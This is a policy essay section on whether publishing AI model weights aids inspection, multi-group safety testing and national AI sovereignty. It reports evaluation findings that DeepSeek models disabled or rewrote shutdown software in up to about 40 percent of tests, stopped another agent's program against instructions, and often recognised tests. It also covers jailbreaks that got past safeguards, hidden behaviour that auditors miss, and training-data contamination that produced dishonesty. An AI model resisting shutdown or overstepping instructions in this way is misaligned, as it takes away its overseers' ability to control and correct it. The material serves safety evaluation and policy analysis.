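Goyal and colleagues found a similar weakness in lie detectors. Probes with full access scored 0.99 on average on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types, and access to more of the model sometimes made this worse. Together, these studies support a modest version of the claim about access. The weights help most when the auditor knows roughly what to look for. An auditor can use them to show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it has no hidden behavior.

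### What happens after a flaw is found

The premise that somebody acts on the findings is probably the weakest of the three. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of leading AI systems, and 179 of the findings met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator, so the share left unaddressed is probably lower. The study found some effect on government policy for just 40 of 211 findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

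Publishing the weights lets more people respond to flaws. If a researcher reports a flaw in an open-weight model, a hospital using the model can fine-tune its own copy, add a filter or switch to another model without waiting for the developer. The developer can also avoid the flaw in its next release. But nobody can make other users install a fix, and attackers may learn from the report how to exploit the flaw in their copies.

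A closed provider can protect all its users at once by withdrawing a flawed model, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering version of GPT-4o. People outside the company had noticed that problem without needing the weights. Open weights would compare better if closed providers routinely ignored outsiders, and the Belfer figures give some reason to fear that they do.

### Checking a rival's models

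Inspection may be more valuable when the developer and the inspector are in countries that don't trust each other. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made this case in The Wire China after the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in 2026. Researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and check whether it meets a standard. Unlike with closed models, they write, "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed." They suggest that the two governments begin with a technical working group, which could later develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. (Casper also co-wrote the Belfer study, the review by Paskov and colleagues and the 2024 paper on black-box access, so a good deal of the evidence on outside inspection comes from one researcher's collaborations.)

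The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Loke and Casper worry about this temptation to use safety standards as weapons.

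Open weights provide some protection against biased evaluations. A laboratory in Shanghai or São Paulo that suspects CAISI of bias can download the DeepSeek models it tested and repeat the public tests, but not the private ones. The laboratory also can't examine most of the American models in the comparison, because their weights are closed.

The evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how testing can be limited when evaluators don't have a model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. The two institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. They had to estimate its overall ability in cyberattacks from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. They tested the closed American models with the companies'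 outer safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute is unlikely to get the same cooperation from OpenAI or Anthropic.

For now, the US government can inspect China's best public models more easily than the Chinese government can inspect American ones. Chinese developers might accept this because openness wins them users, but an agreement between rivals would need mutual inspection. Published weights also provide no information about models that a company or an army keeps private, which may be the ones a rival fears most.

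The phrase "no blind trust" fairly describes testing what a model can do. If K3 can attack a simulated company network, American and Chinese testers can both observe it. The phrase is less convincing for hidden behavior, because auditors often miss it. A government that adopts a foreign open-weight model still has to trust, to some extent, that the developer didn't plant hidden behavior in it.

### Vetted auditors as an alternative

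A company could instead keep its weights private and let a few trusted auditors work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for this with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own tests.

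On paper, vetted access shows outsiders more than downloaded weights do. OpenAI promised Apollo access to some unreleased models, relevant training data and records of how the company monitors its systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise while a company is still training it or using it internally. Such tests could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, for example, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Published weights have the same limitation, since they also show outsiders only a finished model, and unlike vetted access, they let criminals get a copy.

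In practice, the company decides how much its auditors see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that they don't provide the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterization and said that discussions were continuing.

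The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had even narrower terms. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people, that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both companies have publicly endorsed editorial independence. Apollo did secure the right to describe the limits of its access, which allows a dispute like this one to become public.

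The case for publishing weights as a means of inspection would be much weaker if governments required developers to give auditors deep access and had someone other than the developer choose the auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it doesn't define "appropriate". The British security think tank RUSI (2026) has consulted 39 experts on the risks of different types of access and how to reduce them.

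Supporters of open weights can reply that researchers outside the United States and Europe would rarely be chosen as auditors. All four of OpenAI's auditors are based in the United States or Britain. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 developer reports on AI models. Developers did 68 percent of the evaluations themselves, and the same few outside groups appeared repeatedly. The study doesn't establish how often companies turn away researchers from other countries, but their incentive to do so is fairly clear. Reuters reports that the companies fear embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. A company that has this worry about a London non-profit will not invite a team from Shanghai. A Brazilian team would attract less suspicion but would still be competing for very few places.

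This reply is strongest where a government has good reason to distrust foreign auditors, because a report from London is then no substitute for its own inspection. It is weaker when the aim is to find and fix flaws. If Apollo finds a dangerous flaw and OpenAI fixes it, users in Brazil are safer too, even though no Brazilian took part. Local researchers might notice failures in Portuguese that Apollo would miss, but many of those would show up in the model's answers, so cheap and generous server access could be enough to find them.

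Even so, inspection is a better reason to publish some weights than to publish the most dangerous ones. Taylor, Sheshadri, Lamerton, Casademunt and their colleagues all experimented on open-weight models, mostly versions of Llama and Qwen that were well behind the best closed systems of the time. Researchers in any country can use such models to develop ways of finding hidden behavior, and vetted auditors can then try those methods on models too dangerous to release. Some methods may fail on larger models, which is a reason to give auditors real access to those models, but not a strong reason to give everyone access.

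## Testing by many groups

DeepSeek has assessed the risks of its own models without publishing the results, according to unnamed sources in a South China Morning Post report cited by Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. Outside groups have published much more. Between April and November 2026, at least four in China and the United States tested models from DeepSeek's V4 family, each looking for something different.

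Supporters of open weights see this kind of testing as a safety benefit in its own right. This argument is about how many outsiders examine a model and how varied they are, while the argument from inspection was about how deeply an outsider can look. A developer's staff mostly work in one or two languages and share assumptions about what might go wrong. Independent teams in many countries should find failures that the staff miss, and can then build defenses that everyone may use. In the risk policy it published on 3 December, DeepSeek argues that open weights help the open-source community build new safety tools, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Cheng (2026), in the Chinese article *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules*, adds that DeepSeek expects customizable defenses to reduce everyone's dependence on any single point of failure.

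Testing by many teams can make a flaw much more likely to be found. If each team has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw and twenty teams search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 88 percent. But if all twenty run the same public benchmark, they will mostly find the same things, and the chance may stay close to 10 percent. Some flaws are also invisible to most teams. If a model stops refusing dangerous requests when someone asks in Yoruba, twenty teams that speak only English and Mandarin will probably never notice.

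### Four tests of one model family

The US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities and estimated in April that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. In May the American non-profit FAR.AI attacked the model's built-in safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards at least 98 percent of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

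Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how a later model, V4.1 Flash, behaved as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own with software tools. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several evaluations, including scenarios about blackmail. But in one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. When warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

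The broadest of the four tests is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers a newer version of V4 Pro than the one CAISI and FAR.AI tested. Concordia examined cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran tests with and without guardrails.

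Concordia found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model could help someone find and exploit security holes but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely than the other models.

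The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's defenses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, and guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. A company that downloads the model and adds no filters of its own therefore gets a system considerably less safe than DeepSeek's own service.

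Concordia's 40 percent and Fangcun's 39 percent come from tests of different models, so they do not confirm the same result. Concordia's lower figure comes from adding guardrails, while Fangcun's comes from changing the instructions. Both groups also warn that the model often appeared to recognize that it was in a test, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often it would resist shutdown in ordinary use. The two results do support the weaker conclusion that recent DeepSeek models sometimes resist shutdown when nobody has told them not to.

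Fangcun's result is still valuable because DeepSeek paid for Concordia's tests. Concordia says that it designed and interpreted the tests alone, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. These are good terms, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has some reason to be lenient. Fangcun took no money, free computing resources or special access from DeepSeek and found a similar problem, which makes it harder to dismiss either result as biased by its funding.

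### Monitoring many models at once

Concordia runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to try to find out whether models in general are becoming safer, which a single evaluation can't show. It describes the platform as China's first of its kind run by a third party. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia scored the models on abilities and safety in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

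Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index. Over the preceding year, the highest index reached by any model rose 17 percent for chemical risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The most capable models were mostly closed. Otherwise, open-weight and closed models were similar in ability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower.

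That similarity is encouraging for supporters of open weights, but a fair comparison of the danger would require testing open-weight models after trying to train away their refusals.

The first report also shows why a variety of tests matters. Concordia used two benchmarks to measure how often models refused harmful biology requests. Forty percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the requests on one benchmark, but only 15 percent did on the other. Even an honest developer that ran only the first would have had a much more favorable view of its safeguards.

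AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, summarized the first-quarter 2026 report as showing better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that several models had crossed a key threshold. The risk indices rose severalfold in the same update. The models improved a great deal over that period, but the increase is so much larger than those in the first report that changes in the platform's tests and scoring may explain some of it.

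Shanghai AI Laboratory's own assessments cover some dangers that Concordia's four areas leave out or treat only broadly. Its researchers test for persuasion, strategic deception, collusion between models, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control, as well as cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. For cyberattacks, they added 17 complex scenarios to an existing benchmark. They have also studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and how agents behave in online communities. In another experiment, contaminating as little as 1 to 5 percent of a model's training data made it dishonest about unrelated subjects. An ordinary safety benchmark would have missed this, because it tests the finished model and not what happens when a customer trains it on slightly bad data.

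### How much of this testing needed the weights

Concordia ran its whole evaluation of V4 Pro through an API, including the part without guardrails. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, which anyone can pay to use. So neither of the two most detailed Chinese evaluations of DeepSeek's recent models required downloading the weights.

Large-scale testing of closed models is also common. The security company Gray Swan has published safety results for 78 models, both open-weight and closed. Many of its attacks come from 19 public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a total of 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the crowd of testers that supporters of open weights have in mind, and most of these testers needed only a chat window.

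Testing in many languages also doesn't require public weights, since a Tamil speaker can recognize an insulting stereotype by reading a model's answer. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited people from nine Asian countries, including China and India, to test four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. Three of the models had public weights, but the fourth was Anthropic's Claude, which participants could only reach through a server.

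Testers have also built shared defenses for closed models. FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four closed models under identical conditions. Those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of the other two were broken for less than $300 each. FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) with a proposed minimum standard for all developers, consisting entirely of defenses that some already use. Companies with weaker safeguards could adopt it without anyone publishing weights.

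So the number of testers depends more on money, skill and cheap access than on whether the weights are public. Supporters of open weights can reply that a closed provider can take this access away by raising its prices, closing a critic's account or refusing customers from a whole country. If DeepSeek closed Fangcun's account, Fangcun could still rent an open-weight DeepSeek model from another company. The chipmaker Nvidia offers the version of V4 Pro that Concordia tested, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. This protection requires public weights, but it doesn't require every tester to own expensive hardware.

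Testers also sometimes need a model that will attempt dangerous tasks. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and several closed models the same kinds of cyberattack and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyberattack benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic wants the model to refuse, but outsiders then cannot tell how dangerous it would be in the hands of someone who got past its refusals. With an open-weight model, a tester can train the refusals away and measure what the model can do, without asking the company for a special version.

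This part of the reply is partly circular. Testing without guardrails matters so much for open-weight models because anyone can run them without guardrails. The 40 percent figure in Concordia's shutdown test would matter less if every user had to go through DeepSeek's filters, though it would still matter somewhat, since filters fail, thieves steal weights and companies may use their own models internally with fewer protections. But publishing the weights created some of the danger that outsiders find by testing without guardrails. DeepSeek partly accepts this point in its new policy, which requires such tests before the company publishes its more capable models.

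Repeatability is a less obvious but probably more important advantage of public weights. A provider can change a model on its servers without telling anyone, so two groups that get different results can't be sure they tested the same thing. Fangcun's tests ran from 4 to 25 October, but the version of V4.1 Flash it reported on came out on 17 October. The earlier runs were presumably on the older models used for comparison, but an outsider could check this only against Fangcun's records and DeepSeek's version labels. Two laboratories that have the weights can confirm that their copies are identical, and one can rerun the other's test years later.

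They can only do so if the test is also public. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. The concern is reasonable, and Concordia checked for the same problem in its DeepSeek evaluation. But outsiders have to rely on the tester when a test is private, much as they rely on the developer when a model is closed. The podcast on Kimi K3 from Tsinghua's CISS discussed what it called a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks". If that turn continues, public weights will do less to make tests repeatable than they could.

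The best reason for testers to have the weights is to run experiments that change the model. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not have studied the effects of contaminated data by sending prompts to a finished model. Closed providers that sell fine-tuning may reject the data such an experiment needs. But as with the research on hidden behavior, scientists can learn much of this from models well behind the frontier.

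### Why flaws in weights are hard to patch

Much of the appeal of the many-testers argument comes from a comparison with open-source software, where programmers have a saying that Eric Raymond called Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." When a user reports a bug, someone finds the faulty lines and rewrites them, the maintainers check the new version, and users install it. Finding the bug is useful largely because the other steps usually follow.

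Models are much harder to repair. Nobody can open the file of weights and delete the lines that make a model resist shutdown, because the behavior comes from the combined effect of a great many numbers. The usual remedy is more training, but this may change other behavior, and it may teach the model to pass the shutdown test without removing the underlying tendency, especially if the model recognizes tests. Outsiders also can't retrain a corrected model from scratch, as programmers rebuild a program from its source code. Even if they could afford the computing power, they would need instructions for recreating the training data, which the major releases that Mozilla examined do not include.

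Developers don't always make the repairs they could. FAR.AI found that a publicly known method of bypassing the safeguards on DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4 Pro. More testers would not have helped, because the flaw was already public. Concordia's later evaluation found that safety had improved substantially in the newer version, which suggests that DeepSeek does fix some things between releases. But this kind of fix comes as a new model, which in this case arrived about four months after the old one, judging by the version numbers.

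According to Cheng, DeepSeek's policy after a release is to follow public research on its models and accept reports of problems through a published contact. That helps with the next release, but people can keep using the old model unchanged. Users of ordinary software also put off updates, sometimes for years, but they usually have a reason to install them because the bugs endanger their own computers.

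Some flaws in models harm the person running them. Neither a hospital nor a bank wants an agent that disables its shutdown software or stops other programs. If a team in Bangalore discovers such a flaw, anyone who runs the model for honest purposes will want the corrected version and can add a filter or clearer instructions in the meantime. Fangcun's results suggest that this can take little effort, since one explicit instruction reduced interference with the shutdown from 39 percent of tests to 2 percent. For these flaws, the comparison with open-source software holds up fairly well, even though the repair takes longer.

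The argument for testing by many groups fails for flaws that help the person running the model to harm others. Someone who wants to attack a power company will keep the old copy of a model rather than install an update that makes it refuse, and may use published test results to choose which model to download. Even if twenty teams discover a dangerous ability after release, they can only warn the power company, which helps if the company has time to prepare.

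More testers therefore help most before a developer publishes the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes pre-release testing for worst-case misuse among its priorities for open-weight models, for example by deliberately retraining a model to cause harm. It also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so finding more failures solves only part of the problem.

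A developer persuaded that many groups should test a model could give teams in several countries access to it through its servers before release, with the guardrails off and fine-tuning allowed. It could publish the weights after the teams had reported their findings and it had fixed what it could. Until then, the teams would need the developer's permission to test. If they found a serious danger that the developer couldn't fix, it could still decide not to publish the weights.

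## Independence from foreign providers

Outside testers who reach a model through its developer's servers can work only as long as the developer lets them. A hospital whose doctors use such a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations is in the same position and has more to lose. If the provider ends the service, patients may come to harm even if the model never gave a wrong answer. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the new version may miss combinations that the old one caught. And if the model misreads local abbreviations, the hospital can't retrain it and depends on a foreign company to do so.

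Some supporters of open weights treat AI sovereignty as a matter of safety as well as national interest. Most AI safety researchers worry about what a dangerous model might do, whereas the sovereignty argument concerns what happens to a hospital, power grid or ministry when a useful model disappears, changes or fails and nobody in the country can do anything about it.

### Three dangers of a foreign closed model

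In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei count "security sovereignty defense" among the strategic reasons for China's open weights. They also see published weights as a hedge against American limits on computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, Zhang and Xu find three dangers in running critical systems on a foreign closed model: data leaves the country, nobody in the country can oversee the model, and its owner can cut off the service at any time. A closed model from a domestic company removes the first two dangers but not the third, because only a user who holds the weights can keep running the model whatever its developer decides.

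This last step is less convincing for China than for most other countries, because Beijing could order a Chinese company to keep serving a hospital but couldn't order OpenAI to. A country without a strong AI developer has no domestic closed model to switch to, so it must choose between a foreign company's servers and weights it can download. Zhang and Xu's argument therefore applies better to Brazil or Kenya than to China, the country they wrote it for.

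Of the three dangers, having the weights protects most reliably against being cut off. A foreign provider could keep data in the customer's country by running its closed model in a data center there. A regulator with the weights can test a model and repeat the tests later, but even auditors who have the weights often miss hidden behavior.

Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, connect sovereignty more closely to the usual worries about AI. In a Chinese article on the rise of "sovereign AI" in the Global South, they argue that AI changes so fast and is so hard to control that states must take charge of its technical safety. They use Brazil and Indonesia as examples, and want China to help such countries by combining open source with local deployment. But a state that takes charge of a model won't necessarily be careful with it, since a ministry that runs its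 own copy can add stricter filters than the developer did or use none.

### Where the computing power is

Vinicius Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the fact that most countries could not train a leading model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a survey that found public cloud regions (groups of data centers that rent out computing power) in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

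These counts make computing power look more evenly spread than it is, because the regions differ greatly in size. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, China has about 15 percent, and all other countries together have roughly a tenth.

Training is also becoming more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. The two researchers, at the University of Surrey in Britain, think countries starting with little or no AI capacity should not try to match this. A government could instead spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on a facility that runs existing models for its most sensitive work. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than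 ten million dollars.

As an even cheaper option, Gomes recommends that countries without GPUs download smaller open-weight models that run on ordinary servers, and adapt them locally. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so one objection is that computing power may soon be cheap enough for everyone. Gomes replies that the largest savings were in running finished models, not in training new ones. A ministry that uses a cheap foreign API also still sends its data abroad and can still lose the service.

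The case for sovereignty depends on how capable a model the country needs, not on Gomes's further claim that restricting open weights moves risk elsewhere. A clinic in the Brazilian interior may get all the independence it wants from a small model that could do little harm, whoever used it. The clinic's needs are a good reason to publish that model, but not to publish one the size of Kimi K3.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

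The US government gave the sovereignty argument its best test so far in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order covering two of its models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

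Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. But the government did not publish it, and Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the letter's exact scope and the reasons for it are known mostly secondhand. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find security holes in software. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

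On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide the next day. As of 30 June, the company was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos for its American and foreign partners.

French and British politicians took the export controls on Anthropic as evidence that relying on foreign providers is risky. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, spoke of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British companies were testing. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who used the models through the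 large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic and not to the platforms. Buying the same model from a second seller therefore gave no protection.

The practical damage was probably smaller than the reaction suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. But the models had been out for only three days, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. The partners using Mythos to find and fix security holes had no equal substitute, though, and the think tank CEPA argues that the order ended up hurting cyber defenders.

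### What an open-weight fallback would have replaced

An organization that already had a good open-weight model running on its own machines would have kept it throughout June. One candidate was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the US government's testers had judged about eight months behind the frontier. That is good enough for summarizing patient records or translating letters, and perhaps for some security work. Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in the Amazon report.

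No downloadable model could have replaced Mythos. Even K3, which came out a month later, never ran its own code on the target in a test of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models succeeded about 20 times on average. Woodward and Rogoyski call a weaker model that a country controls "a floor, not parity". They think it can do much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs and deciding which updates to install first, but expect defenders to suffer if attackers have better models for long.

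In June, most customers didn't need an open-weight fallback, because Anthropic's older closed models still worked. A downloaded copy would have made a large difference only if the order had also covered those models and other American companies' models. The episode shows that a government can cut off a model within hours, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm a cutoff would do or how often one will happen. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use the power again now that one has shown it works. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. An open-weight copy is therefore best thought of as insurance, and a country that runs its hospitals on foreign AI has good reason to keep one.

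The order also shows how two safety goals can conflict. A hospital wants a model that nobody can take away, but everyone else has an interest in dangerous models being recallable. American officials apparently believed they were recalling a dangerous model. Anthropic says they were mistaken, but they may be right next time, and they could not recall a model whose weights were public.

Better rules for recalls would reduce this conflict without requiring anyone to publish model weights. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. However, they point out that Europe, despite its long alliance with Washington, spent heavily on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it could never be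 certain that the United States would keep GPS available in a crisis. Brazil and India have even less reason to be certain that they will keep access to American AI.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that gives up American servers may come to depend on China. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with the spread of Chinese telecom equipment. In 2006 the manufacturer ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalize its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

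Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, accepts that a file of weights differs from a telephone network because its owner can copy it and keep it forever. The dependence comes from the chips and cloud services around the file, the engineers who have learned to work with it, and above all the next release. In 2025, Malaysia announced "sovereign AI" that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, even though both the model and the chips came from Chinese suppliers.

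Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry could still move its work to an American model within a few months. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, written for the Takshashila Institution in India, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) cite a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. According to the study, Chinese open models' share of global use rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. About 40 percent of new language models adapted from existing ones and posted on Hugging Face build on Qwen. But Kotasthane and colleagues don't think these numbers prove lock-in, because customers are locked in only when leaving would be too great a burden, and most could still leave.

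*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), a study of scientists, suggests that the totals exaggerate how much people outside China depend on Chinese models. The study searched 21 million scientific articles for research that used language models. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44 percent of these papers used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. Llama's share fell from 12 percent in 2025 to 8.6 percent.

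Researchers in China account for much of this. Dunivin estimates that, after adjusting for other differences, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1 percent of papers with a Chinese affiliation but only 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models appeared in 18.5 percent of the second group. That group includes Americans and Europeans, so the share using Chinese models may be higher in poorer countries. Scientists can switch models between papers more easily than a ministry can replace a system that its whole staff uses.

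Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to keep using both American and Chinese models, and to build its own strength in a few areas, such as applications and fine-tuning. Some of Southeast Asia's main regional models already mix American and Chinese base models. Using both answers much of the objection, but the best American open-weight model, Ergo, trails China's Kimi K3.1 Pro by almost three months. Indian start-ups also choose Chinese models largely because they are cheap, so the government may find it hard to persuade them to pay for a second supplier.

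### Flaws that come with the weights

A country that downloads a model also gets its developer's choices about what to include and leave out. The Chinese models that gave false answers about Tiananmen would still give them when run on a ministry's own computers. Researchers have trained models to favor a particular politician in ways that auditors mostly failed to detect. In a Stanford HAI article, James Landay says that "open weights answer 'Can I run this?'", but that trust requires more openness.

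Foreign closed models can have the same flaws, so this objection applies to relying on any foreign developer, not especially to open weights. But the developer of a downloaded model can't introduce a new flaw after the ministry has tested it, and the ministry can run the model offline to prevent it from sending data abroad, even if someone has trained it to do so. The ministry can also fine-tune away some of the political bias it knows about, although none of these measures will help much against bias it never notices.

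The greater danger may be losing the filtering, monitoring and repairs that a closed provider does for its customers. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model has to do this work itself or pay someone else to do it. Neglecting it can make a model less safe. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted shutdown far more often without guardrails. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europe can gain the sovereignty benefits of open-source AI only if it also invests in safety. A poor country with few AI engineers might be safer with a well-run foreign service, at least while the service lasts.

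### Imported chips

Countries that hold the weights of a large model still need foreign hardware, because very few can make the accelerators it runs on. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. According to the index, building national data centers to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another kind of American product. Brookings (2026) finds such choke points at every level, from minerals and energy to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries spread their risk among several suppliers and partners.

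Dependence on chips is less dangerous than dependence on a service because a cutoff takes longer to cause harm. If the United States blocks chip sales to Brazil, the chips already in Brazilian data centers will keep working for years, whereas an order like the one in June takes effect the same day. A government with its own chips and weights therefore has time to find another supplier or negotiate.

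Gomes's own proposals could shorten that time. To make open weights safer, Gomes wants chips that can prove what they are running and that limit the computing power available to unapproved work. Whoever controlled the approvals could then interfere with a model inside another country's data center. Gomes would give oversight to an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but countries would have to trust that body a good deal before accepting the chips.

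### If the releases stop

China could also stop publishing its best models. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028, after three changes. China's AI industry would have to shrink to a handful of companies that Beijing can coordinate, foreign customers would have to become dependent on Chinese cloud services, and other countries' open models would have to become good enough that China gained little by publishing more. They think the first change is under way, the second has barely begun and the third has not happened.

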